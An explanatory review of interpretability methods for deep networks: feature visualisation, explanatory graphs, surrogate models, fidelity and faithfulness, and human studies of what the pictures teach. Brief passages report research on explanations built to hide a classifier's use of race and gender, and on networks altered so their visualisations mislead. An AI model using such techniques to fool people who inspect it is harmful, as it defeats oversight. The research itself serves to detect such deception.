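# Component visualisation, semantic graphs and surrogate models as ways to interpret deep networks

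## What are the three ways of making a deep network interpretable?

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a trained neural network has learned and why it gives its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A person can learn almost nothing by reading these numbers. AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying images, has 62 million of them, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020).

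Researchers can interpret a trained network in three ways. Component visualisation produces a picture of what one of the network's components responds to. A semantic graph shows the parts or concepts the network has learned as nodes, and the relations between them as edges. A surrogate model is a formula or decision tree that is fitted to approximate the network's outputs and is simple enough to read.

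### Units, filters and feature maps

A deep network consists of many layers, each of which takes the numbers coming out of the layer before and computes new ones. The computing elements in a layer are units. A unit multiplies each incoming number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

y = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The result y is the unit's activation. Loosely, a high activation means that the input contains whatever pattern the weights pick out.

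Much of this research began with convolutional networks, a kind of image network in which many units share the same weights. Each set of shared weights is called a filter. The network applies the filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations called the filter's feature map. A filter with a 14 × 14 map accounts for 196 units, and a layer of 512 such filters has about 100,000. Filters in low layers usually respond to textures, and filters in high layers more often respond to parts of objects.

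Researchers call the knowledge in such a network implicit because it is not written out in statements such as "gulls have webbed feet". If the network has learned this fact, it is spread over the weights of many filters in several layers and shows only in the way activations rise and fall. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) refers to the "rich implicit patterns" in convolutional layers. Good test results do not reveal which patterns these are. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes a network for recognising attributes of faces that relied on features around the eyes to decide whether a person wore lipstick. Masking the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the lipstick score. A correlation like this is called spurious, because the cue accompanies the right answer in the training data but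 does not determine it.

A network is hard to interpret unit by unit because many filters have several meanings. Zhang, Cao and colleagues describe a filter whose feature map responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. On a single photograph the map shows several peaks, some at parts of the animal and others at background noise, so a strong activation does not identify which part the filter has found. Units and filters that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The horse filter is a mild case, since a head and a neck are next to each other, but a single unit in a language model may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. The usual explanation is superposition, which holds that data contain more distinct features than a layer has units, so training packs the features into overlapping combinations of units. This remains a hypothesis, and some researchers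 do not accept it.

### A picture, a graph or a small predictor

A network might take a photograph of a bird and return a score for each species. Birds are a natural example because they are common in this field. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) call CUB, a set of bird photographs on which people have labelled body parts and attributes, the most widely adopted benchmark for visual explanations. If the network answers "gull", its user may want to know why.

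Component visualisation gives the user an image for a chosen filter, typically one that a computer has optimised to make the filter respond strongly (activation maximisation). The user then interprets the image, for example by concluding from curved, hook-like shapes that the filter detects hooked bills. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) automates this interpretation by comparing each unit's activations with regions that people have labelled as colours, materials, textures, parts, objects or scenes, and giving the unit the label that fits best.

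A semantic graph would show the user nodes for parts such as the bill and the edge of the wing, and the edges between nodes would record which patterns occur together and their relative positions. The explanatory graph, which Quanshi Zhang and his co-authors extract from convolutional networks, gives a mixed filter several nodes, so the horse filter would contribute one for the head and one for the neck. On a new photograph, the graph indicates which parts are present and where. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compares it to a dictionary that condenses the hundreds of thousands of activations in a layer into thousands of nodes. That is still far more than a person can take in at a glance.

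A surrogate model makes its own predictions, which the user can work out by hand and compare with the network's. It could be a decision tree that checks the bill and then the feet, or a weighted sum over regions of a single photograph, such as the method LIME fits. A picture of a filter makes no predictions, and a graph of parts can locate a bill but doesn't name the species, so neither allows this comparison.

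### Where the division comes from

Zhang and Zhu's 2018 survey of convolutional networks is the closest precedent for this three-way division, but it divided the field differently. It listed visualisation; diagnosis, which looks for flaws and for the image regions that matter to an output; disentangling mixed filters into explanatory graphs and decision trees; and building networks that are interpretable from the start. A fifth category covered using these interpretable representations to train new models with little human labelling. The survey put LIME under diagnosis and grouped decision trees with graphs. Zhang and Zhu called graphs a "more thorough explanation" than visualisation or diagnosis, but they had helped to invent the graphs, so their ranking is not neutral.

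Other papers from the same year classified the methods differently. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) listed feature visualisation, attribution (scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output) and dimensionality reduction as the main methods, and criticised researchers for studying them in isolation. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2018) treated distillation, the transfer of a network's knowledge into a more readable model, as a separate, emerging direction. A year later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, also counted the explanatory graph and the decision tree as distillation. The graph had thus changed category within about a year, in papers that share several authors.

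The later surveys sort methods along several dimensions. Yu Zhang, Tiňo and their co-authors use three: whether a method leaves the network as it is or changes its training, what type of explanation it gives, and how much of the input space the explanation covers. Wan and colleagues use four, namely intent, object, presentation and methodology, and allow a method to have several tags. The surveys therefore classify the same products quite differently.

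| Survey | Picture of a unit | Graph of parts | Linear surrogate | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhu | Visualisation | Disentangling | Diagnosis (LIME) | Disentangling |
| Yu Zhang and colleagues | Hidden semantics | No entry | Attribution (LIME) | Rules |
| Wan and colleagues | Exemplar | Structured representation | Knowledge distillation | Structured representation |

Yu Zhang and colleagues object to an earlier survey's grouping of linear surrogates with extracted rules, because a linear surrogate usually explains one prediction while extracted rules usually explain the whole network. The objection is fair as far as scope goes, but both are still small models that stand in for a large one, and both can go wrong by reproducing the network's answers for the wrong reasons.

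The families also overlap. People often reserve the word "post-hoc" for surrogates, but *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies it to any attempt to understand a trained model, so a graph extracted after training is also post-hoc. Some graphs for language models depict a surrogate, because researchers first replace certain layers with more readable substitutes and then trace influences through the replacement. Researchers also use pictures to show what the nodes of an explanatory graph represent. The three families differ in the object each one produces.

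### Networks designed to be interpretable

These methods all interpret a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to change the training so that the resulting network is interpretable. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (2020) calls this approach "interpretable-by-design" and contrasts it with summarising a trained model using a sparse linear classifier or a shallow tree.

The interpretable convolutional network of Quanshi Zhang, Wang and their co-authors attacks the problem of the horse filter directly. During training they add a penalty for each filter f in a high layer:

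Loss_f = −MI(X; Ω)

Here X is the set of feature maps that the filter produces on the training images, and Ω is the set of positions where its part could be, plus one case for "part absent". MI is mutual information, which is high when the position of the part largely determines the map. For a 14 × 14 map there are 196 templates, each with a single peak at a different position, and one template with no peak. Training pushes the map on each image towards one of these templates, so the filter learns to respond at a single place on images of one category and not to respond to images of other categories. Nobody has to label parts, because training determines which part each filter detects, though that part may be a piece of the body that has no name. The inventors acknowledge that the method may slightly reduce accuracy.

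Concept bottleneck models go further by making the network first predict concepts that people have defined, such as "hooked bill" or "webbed feet", and then name the species using only those predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that this kind of design makes the explanation correct. They argue that inherent interpretability is a claim, which researchers should test exactly as they test explanations made after training. Results from Wan and colleagues support this. On the CUB birds, they set the most influential concepts in six bottleneck designs to zero and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction dropped. The score was 0.84 for a recent design called VLG-CBM, about 0.02 for the original concept bottleneck model and 0.00 for another design, LaBo. A low score may only mean that the evidence is spread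 over many concepts, but a user would still be mistaken to take the top few as the reason for the answer.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Whether an explanation is any good depends partly on what one asks of it, and two demands are easy to confuse. Fidelity is agreement in outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it for an explanation E, itself a small model, and a black box B:

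fidelity = 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) = 𝔼ₚ₍ₓ₎[ℓ(E(x), B(x))]

The loss ℓ can be 1 when the two models disagree on an input x and 0 when they agree. L, the average loss over the input distribution p(x), is then the rate of disagreement, and fidelity is the share of inputs on which the models agree. Faithfulness also requires the explanation to reflect the computation that the network performs. Usage varies, and Wan and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement with the network's internal logic.

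A surrogate can have high fidelity and still misdescribe how a network works. Suppose the bird network has learned to separate water birds from land birds by the background alone. In a test set of 1,000 photographs, 980 show the bird in its usual surroundings, and webbed feet are visible on all of the water birds and none of the land birds. A surrogate that uses only the feet will agree with the network on those 980 photographs, a fidelity of 98%, but it will be wrong about how the network reaches every one of its answers. A photograph of a duck on a lawn reveals the difference, because the surrogate classifies the duck as a water bird and the network classifies it as a land bird.

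Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity, since correlated features can substitute for one another. They also built a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, and a high-fidelity explanation that mentioned neither, citing factors such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the explanation than when they saw the actual rules. The black box was a readable rule set rather than a deep network, so the experimenters knew what the explanation left out.

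Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation's power to convince people its plausibility, and they argue that it should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Their hypothetical example shows that an explanation can help people without describing the network. A system marks the words in a text that supposedly drove its answer, but it actually marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although no explanation had anything to do with the computation.

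Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because there is no independent record of the network's reasoning to check against. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that using fidelity as a stand-in assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The bird surrogate violates this assumption. Other tests rest on other assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with results that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

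Explanations also differ in reach. A local explanation covers one input or its surroundings, and a global one covers the whole network or task. Some fall in between, such as a rule that holds for a group of similar photographs. LIME's weights for the gull photograph are local, while a decision tree fitted to the network's answers on all species is global. An explanatory graph summarises patterns from the whole training set, but the parts it marks on a particular photograph are specific to that photograph. Pictures of filters are hard to classify because they describe only one component but are not tied to any one input. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that local explanations suit someone who reviews every decision, and global ones suit someone who must approve a model before it starts making decisions on its own.

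## How is a picture of what a unit responds to made?

The usual way to picture a unit is activation maximisation. Unlike training, it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts an image until the unit's activation is as high as it will go. Dumitru Erhan and his co-authors introduced the method in 2009, and Google's DeepDream program made it famous in 2015. Most later work builds on the techniques that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs.

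### Climbing towards a high activation

The method looks for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [f(x) − λR(x)]

Here f(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the x at which the expression is largest. No computer can try every image, so the method climbs in small steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
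2. Run the image through the network and record f(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∇ₓ[f(x) − λR(x)], which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the expression would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Change all the pixels a little in that direction: x ← x + η∇ₓ[f(x) − λR(x)], where η is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, stop after 1,000 steps, and Olah and his co-authors stopped after 2,560.

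The same loop works for any part of a network whose output has a gradient. For a filter, f usually covers the whole feature map, so the pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. For a class such as "gull", f should be the score the network computes before it converts its scores into probabilities. Olah and colleagues found that maximising the probability gives worse pictures. The standard explanation is that the probability can rise without more evidence for a gull. If the gull score is 2 and the score of the only other class, tern, is 1, the gull probability is 73%. Lowering the tern score to −3 raises the gull probability to 99%, even though the gull score is still 2.

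### Why the unpenalised picture looks like noise

If λ is zero, the loop reliably finds images that produce very high activations but look like static. This is partly because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A unit might simply add up these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.1 in magnitude. Changing every number by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the activation, would then raise it by about 150, though a person would barely see the change. Adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same sensitivity.

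This explains the strength of the response but not the fine, regular texture of the static. Olah and colleagues trace much of the texture to the operations that shrink feature maps between layers. These operations skip positions on a regular grid, so each one adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient when the computer works backwards through it. Every step then adds some of this pattern to the image. The researchers acknowledge that nobody fully understands the effect.

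An image can be described as a sum of waves of light and dark. Slow waves (low frequencies) carry the broad shapes, and fast waves (high frequencies) carry changes from one pixel to the next. Most of a photograph's content is in the slow waves. The static has far too much in the fast waves, so most of the remedies suppress them.

### Penalties, shifts and waves

A frequency penalty makes rapid changes costly. The commonest is total variation, the average difference between neighbouring pixels:

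R(x) = (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

for an image H pixels high and W wide. In a single row of eight pixels, the flickering pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 contains seven jumps, while 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 contains one. The penalty falls mostly on the flicker, but the clean edge pays something too, and a unit that detects edges or fine feathers will look blurrier than it should. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

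Another method is to randomly move, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that the picture has to keep the activation high under all these small changes. Static cannot do this because its effect depends on exact pixel positions, whereas a bill still activates the unit after moving two pixels to the left. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

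Olah and colleagues also adjusted the image's Fourier representation instead of its pixels. This representation is a list z of the strengths and positions of the waves that make up the image. The gradient step changes z, and the computer converts z to pixels with the inverse Fourier transform, x = F⁻¹(z), only to run the network. Because photographs contain much more of the low-frequency waves, the method rescales the frequencies to even them out, which lets broad shapes form early. Every image is still possible and the best one is the same as before, but the search takes a different path and may end at a different local maximum. They could not tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also leads it to better-looking maxima.

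One can also restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but nobody can be sure whether a detail such as a feathered texture comes from the unit or the generator. Several later methods avoid generators for this reason.

### MACO

These remedies stop working on deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the 2017 recipe to make a picture of every class of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. They averaged the pictures' frequencies and compared them with those of the photographs in ImageNet, the standard training collection. The pictures had much more energy in the high frequencies. Pictures from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

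Their method, MACO, turns the penalty into a fixed rule. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is how strong it is, and a phase φ, which is where its crests lie. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over natural photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ 𝔼_τ[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ], with r = 𝔼ₓ|F(x)|

In the second expression, x ranges over the photographs. The random change τ crops the image, on average to a quarter of its size, and adds a little noise. There is no longer a λ to tune, and there are half as many values to optimise. The fast waves can never be stronger than in an average photograph, so static cannot dominate the picture. The choice of phase is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by the phase of an image and much less by its magnitudes.

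To test the pictures, Fel and colleagues ran six other classifiers on them. For pictures made from a vision transformer, these classifiers predicted the intended class in 48 to 84% of cases with MACO and in 25 to 62% with the 2017 recipe. This is good evidence that the pictures contain something recognisable, but weaker evidence about the unit, because a more natural-looking picture can activate it less strongly. When the researchers removed a transparency mask, the cropping and the noise from MACO one after another, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7 while the pictures became less like real photographs. They also warn that a picture of a spurious cue might need an unnatural mix of frequencies, which MACO rules out.

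### One picture, one peak

All of these methods climb to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. A toy unit makes the problem plain. Let an "image" consist of two numbers, a for the amount of horse's head and b for the amount of neck, and let the unit compute

f(a, b) = max(2a, 1.5b)

on inputs of length at most 1, so that √(a² + b²) ≤ 1. This limit does the job of the penalty. The strongest response is 2, at (1, 0).

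If the climb starts at (0.2, 0.9), 2a is 0.4 and 1.5b is 1.35, so the activation is 1.35 and depends only on b. The gradient is (0, 1.5), and a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.2, 1.05). This point is longer than 1, so it is scaled back to length 1, which gives about (0.19, 0.98). Each further step raises b, and each rescaling shrinks a, until the climb ends at (0, 1) with an activation of 1.5. The picture shows only a neck, so a viewer would not learn from it that the unit responds more strongly to heads. More steps would not help, because the path to (1, 0) along the edge of the allowed region passes through (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is only 1.2, and gradient ascent does not move towards lower activations. If the starting points are spread evenly over the region where a and b are positive, 41% of climbs end at the neck, the weaker pattern, and the other 59% end at the head, so their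 pictures leave out the neck.

Zhang and colleagues raise this objection in their work on explanatory graphs. They argue that when a filter represents several patterns, a gradient-based picture shows either one of them or a chaotic mixture. The argument supports their own alternative, but it is correct about gradient ascent, and it applies to cases like the horse filter.

The obvious response is to make several pictures. Some researchers start the climb from different photographs, such as (0.9, 0.2) in the toy case. Olah and colleagues instead optimise several pictures at once and add a term that favours differences between them. One unit in GoogLeNet had produced a picture that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The varied set included pictures with no eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. Photographs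 that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars. However, the added term can put stray eyes into a picture. A set of four pictures also doesn't reveal whether there is a fifth pattern, so this method reduces Zhang's problem without removing it.

### Decoders and real photographs

Another method reconstructs an image from a feature map that the network has already produced. It uses an up-convolutional network, a decoder trained on pairs of feature maps and photographs to rebuild the photograph from the map. The decoder's layers enlarge the grid where the original network's layers shrink it. Once trained, it turns any feature map into an image in one pass. Zhang and Zhu point out that this image is not mathematically guaranteed to reflect what the original network represents. A decoder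 trained on many photographs of gulls can add a yellow bill because gulls have them, even if the feature map holds no information about colour. An alternative without a decoder is to optimise an image until its activations match those of a chosen photograph, as Fel and colleagues also do with MACO. Matching the activations does not require restoring details that the network has discarded.

The simplest method, which needs no optimisation, is to run a large collection of images through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the top ten or twenty. The images are real and often varied, and those further down the list show what activates the unit moderately. For a filter, one usually crops each image to the region that caused the activation. This region is smaller than one would expect from the filter's position in the network, and Zhang and Zhu credit Bolei Zhou and colleagues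 with a way of measuring it accurately.

Real images can make it hard to tell which feature a unit responds to, because features occur together in them. If the top twenty images for a unit all show gulls over water, the unit may respond to the bill, the white feathers or the waves. An optimised picture can show which, because the optimisation selects only for what raises the activation. The image collection also limits what one can find. If it contains no puffins, a unit that responds to puffins will look like a gull unit.

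### Giving a unit a name

Someone still has to look at each picture and interpret it, which is impractical for a network with thousands of units. Network Dissection, the labelling method of Zhou, Bau and their co-authors, replaces the viewer with a score. It uses Broden, a set of images that people have labelled pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method marks the pixels where the activation is high and compares this area M with the area L that carries a label:

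IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit is active on 400 pixels, 600 pixels carry the label "bill", and 200 belong to both areas, the score is 200/800, or 0.25. The unit gets the label with the highest score, but only from the labels that people have marked on the images. Zhang and colleagues note that the method considers only the top 0.5% of each filter's activations. It therefore misses weaker responses to other things.

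CLIP-Dissect replaces the outlines with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP converts both pictures and phrases into vectors, placing a picture's vector close to that of a phrase that describes it. The user supplies a list of candidate words, and the method picks the one that best fits the images to which the unit responds. To change the vocabulary, the user edits the list instead of outlining thousands of objects.

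*SemanticLens*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, builds a searchable index of the whole network. It collects highly activating image patches for each unit and uses CLIP to convert them into a vector, so that every unit becomes a point in CLIP's space. A user can then type "watermark" to find units that respond to watermarks, together with the training images behind them. For a network that diagnoses skin cancer, the user can check whether any unit corresponds to a sign that doctors use, such as a blue-whitish veil. The index also allows comparisons between networks. Fraunhofer HHI presents the tool as suitable for auditing, but every answer depends on how CLIP places the patches, and a sign that CLIP represents badly would be hard to find.

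A name chosen in any of these ways is a hypothesis about the unit, which Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Their method, SIEVE, takes the 20 images that activate a unit most, crops and clusters them, and uses CLIP to propose two names for each cluster. It then uses an image generator to make new pictures from each name and measures how often these activate the unit. For one unit in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures generated from "curly dense coat" activated the unit at a rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for "small round beards".

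Ji and colleagues ran the same test on names from older methods, using the second-to-last layer of a larger network, ResNet-50. The average rate was 45% for Network Dissection, 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 86% for SIEVE. Some of SIEVE's lead probably comes from using this same test to discard bad names. The older methods' low rates are more informative, because they imply that a plausible label often fails on new images. The test shows that coats activate the unit, but it would not reveal that rugs do too.

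### Vision transformers

Most of these methods were developed for convolutional networks, and a vision transformer has no feature maps of the same kind. It cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through blocks that alternately exchange information between patches (attention) and process each patch separately (feed-forward layers). Researchers treat each position in the list as a unit and combine its activations over all patches. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) obtained readable pictures by gradient ascent for units in the feed-forward layers of a common model, but not for units in the keys, queries and values, the lists that control attention. The proposed explanation is that features are more crowded in the keys, queries and values, which have only 768 numbers per patch, compared with 3,072 in the feed-forward layers.

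Zhu and Cangelosi compared a vision transformer with three convolutional networks in 2025. For the class "ladybug", all four produced red and black spots. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, with no clear outlines, which they attribute to attention spreading information over the whole image. However, they judged the pictures by eye, and another result from the same year suggests that the diffuseness comes partly from the optimisation method.

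That result comes from *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025). The method gathers reference photographs, either from a class or from the patches that most activate a unit. Instead of maximising the activation, it adjusts the new image until the activations in selected layers have the same distribution as in the references. It compares distributions by sorting both sets of activations and measuring the differences. Suppose a filter has activations 0, 1, 2 and 8 on a real photograph, where one bill causes the peak, and 1, 9, 9 and 9 on an artificial image covered in bills. The sorted values differ by 1, 8, 7 and 1, for a mean squared error of 28.75. VITAL therefore penalises the repeated bills, which ordinary activation maximisation would reward.

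Görgün and colleagues used a network to make pictures of ImageNet classes, then checked whether that network and CLIP each assigned the pictures to the right class. The table gives the percentage correct for ResNet50 and for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer.

| Picture made with | ResNet50: own answer | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: own answer | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
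| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures about as well as it recognises photographs. But the method starts from photographs of the class, so we would expect its results to resemble the class. The pictures are closer to a summary of those reference images than to the unit's ideal input, and they inherit the gaps in the collection the images came from. MACO does much worse in this comparison than in its inventors' own tests, which used different networks and different judges. In both cases, the inventors of the new method ran the comparison.

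A second line of work still uses optimisation, but pictures learned features instead of raw units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, from which it can reconstruct the original values. If superposition is right, these features should be easier to picture than raw units. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) directly compared the two in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. For each photograph, they found the six units or features that contributed most to the network's answer, made a MACO picture of the six together, and checked whether the network gave the picture the same class as the photograph. For a vision transformer, the classes matched for 11% of pictures made from raw units and 99% of those made from autoencoder features. For the convolutional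 ResNet-50, using autoencoder features slightly lowered the figure, from 92% to 83%. The trouble with transformers therefore seems to come largely from the choice of what to picture. Transcoders, the learned substitutes for transformer layers, produce similar features.

*SALVE* (2025) likewise applies activation maximisation to autoencoder features, starting from noise and using random shifts, rotations and rescaling. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often respond to only a few patches of an image, and sometimes to just one, so a whole top-activating image gives little idea of what they respond to. Showing the patches themselves solves this problem.

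Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the same combination to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. In the layer they studied, the picture for a raw unit was a jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur, while the pictures for autoencoder features showed human figures, roses and cables. The picture for one feature showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. The real images that activated this feature shared no object or texture, only a diagonal composition, which a viewer could easily have missed without the optimised picture.

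Starting from noise failed every time in this model, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski began with an image that the model generated while they artificially amplified the feature. The final pictures for the diagonal and human-figure features seem unlikely to simply preserve the starting images, which were mostly uniform washes of grey, beige or blue. However, the study covers one layer, and only its two authors judged the pictures.

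### Heat maps answer a different question

A heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, is an overlay on one input that marks the regions that contributed most to an output. People easily confuse it with a picture of a unit, and some papers have called it "feature visualisation". Both can be made using the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels. The simplest heat map computes this gradient once, on a fixed photograph, and displays its size at each pixel. Activation maximisation computes such a gradient thousands of times and changes the image after each one.

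Fel and colleagues describe the difference between a heat map and a picture of a filter as "where" against "what". If a heat map of a gull photograph is bright over the bill, the bill mattered to the classification, but the map does not show whether the network responded to its hooked shape, its yellow colour or the red spot near its tip. A picture of the relevant filter might show that, but not whether the filter affected the classification of this photograph.

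Heat maps can nevertheless improve pictures of units. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects animal ears. In an earlier layer, one channel was strongly active on the ear and another on the background, but tracing the unit's activation backwards showed that only the ear channel contributed to it. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its contribution before matching distributions, which keeps the background out of the picture of the ear.

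## Do these pictures tell people what the unit does?

A picture can look convincing and still teach a viewer little about the unit. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, measured how much people learn from such pictures. Participants looked at pictures of a unit, made with the 2017 method of Olah and his co-authors, and then predicted how the unit would respond to photographs they had not seen.

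### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

The first of these studies, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020), tested filters from GoogLeNet. On each trial, the participant had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activates a filter. In two of the three conditions, the participant also saw nine reference images that strongly activate the filter and nine that activate it very weakly. These were optimised pictures in one condition and real photographs in the other. The third condition had no reference images.

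Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised pictures, in 92% with photographs, and in close to 50% (the score for guessing) with no references. Someone who knows the answer in 64% of trials and guesses in the rest would score 82%, so the optimised pictures clearly helped. But the photographs, included only as a baseline, helped more. With photographs, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident.

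A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the result. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. Scores were only slightly higher for filters with especially clear pictures than for random ones.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and her co-authors argue that this is the right test because people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. They also made the task as easy as they could by using test photographs from the two extremes of the filter's activations, so the 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score.

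### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

The main advantage Olah and his co-authors claimed for optimised pictures is that they separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to a gull's bill but not to the water around it, a person who has understood this should be able to predict that covering the bill lowers the activation more than covering the water.

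Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, turned this prediction into a task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where it did so least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. The researchers recruited 323 people online and showed each participant only one kind of reference image.

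Participants were right in about 67% of trials with optimised pictures, and in 66 to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. People who saw no references still scored 60%, presumably because they guessed that the main object matters. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have scored 63%. The two lead authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so a lack of effort or understanding does not explain the low scores.

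| Task and references | Optimised pictures | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | 72% | 91% | – |
| Second experiment, one strong image | about 65% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | about 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

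The covering task is imprecise, since a large square may hide the bill and half of the head. It also became easier when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Even so, if optimised pictures helped people understand what causes the activation better than photographs do, people should have done at least somewhat better with them. The pictures may contain information that people can't extract.

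### Larger and newer networks

There were reasons to hope that progress in computer vision would solve the problem. A larger network has more units, so it has less need to pack several features into each one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might use features people recognise.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the first task, in which people choose between two photographs. The study compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, including versions trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

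With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Optimised pictures were less helpful than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. They did not make any for vision transformers because they knew of no accepted method. Among the networks with optimised pictures, the more accurate ones tended to have less helpful pictures. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had significantly more helpful optimised pictures than the ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs were still more helpful.

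The most damaging result came from making the test slightly harder. For two of the networks, the researchers stopped using the most extreme test photographs and took the strongly activating one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so it still activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs would. Scores fell almost to chance with optimised pictures and dropped sharply with photographs. People had learned something about the unit's most extreme responses but little about the rest of its behaviour.

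These experiments tested the 2017 recipe on individual units. They did not test MACO, VITAL or pictures of autoencoder features, which may be easier to interpret. The scores for newer methods in the previous section came from classifiers, and a classifier's ability to recognise a gull in a picture does not show that a person could use the picture to predict what the unit will do.

### Networks altered to produce false pictures

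Besides being unhelpful, the pictures can be false. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They built networks that show activation maximisation is unreliable by this definition.

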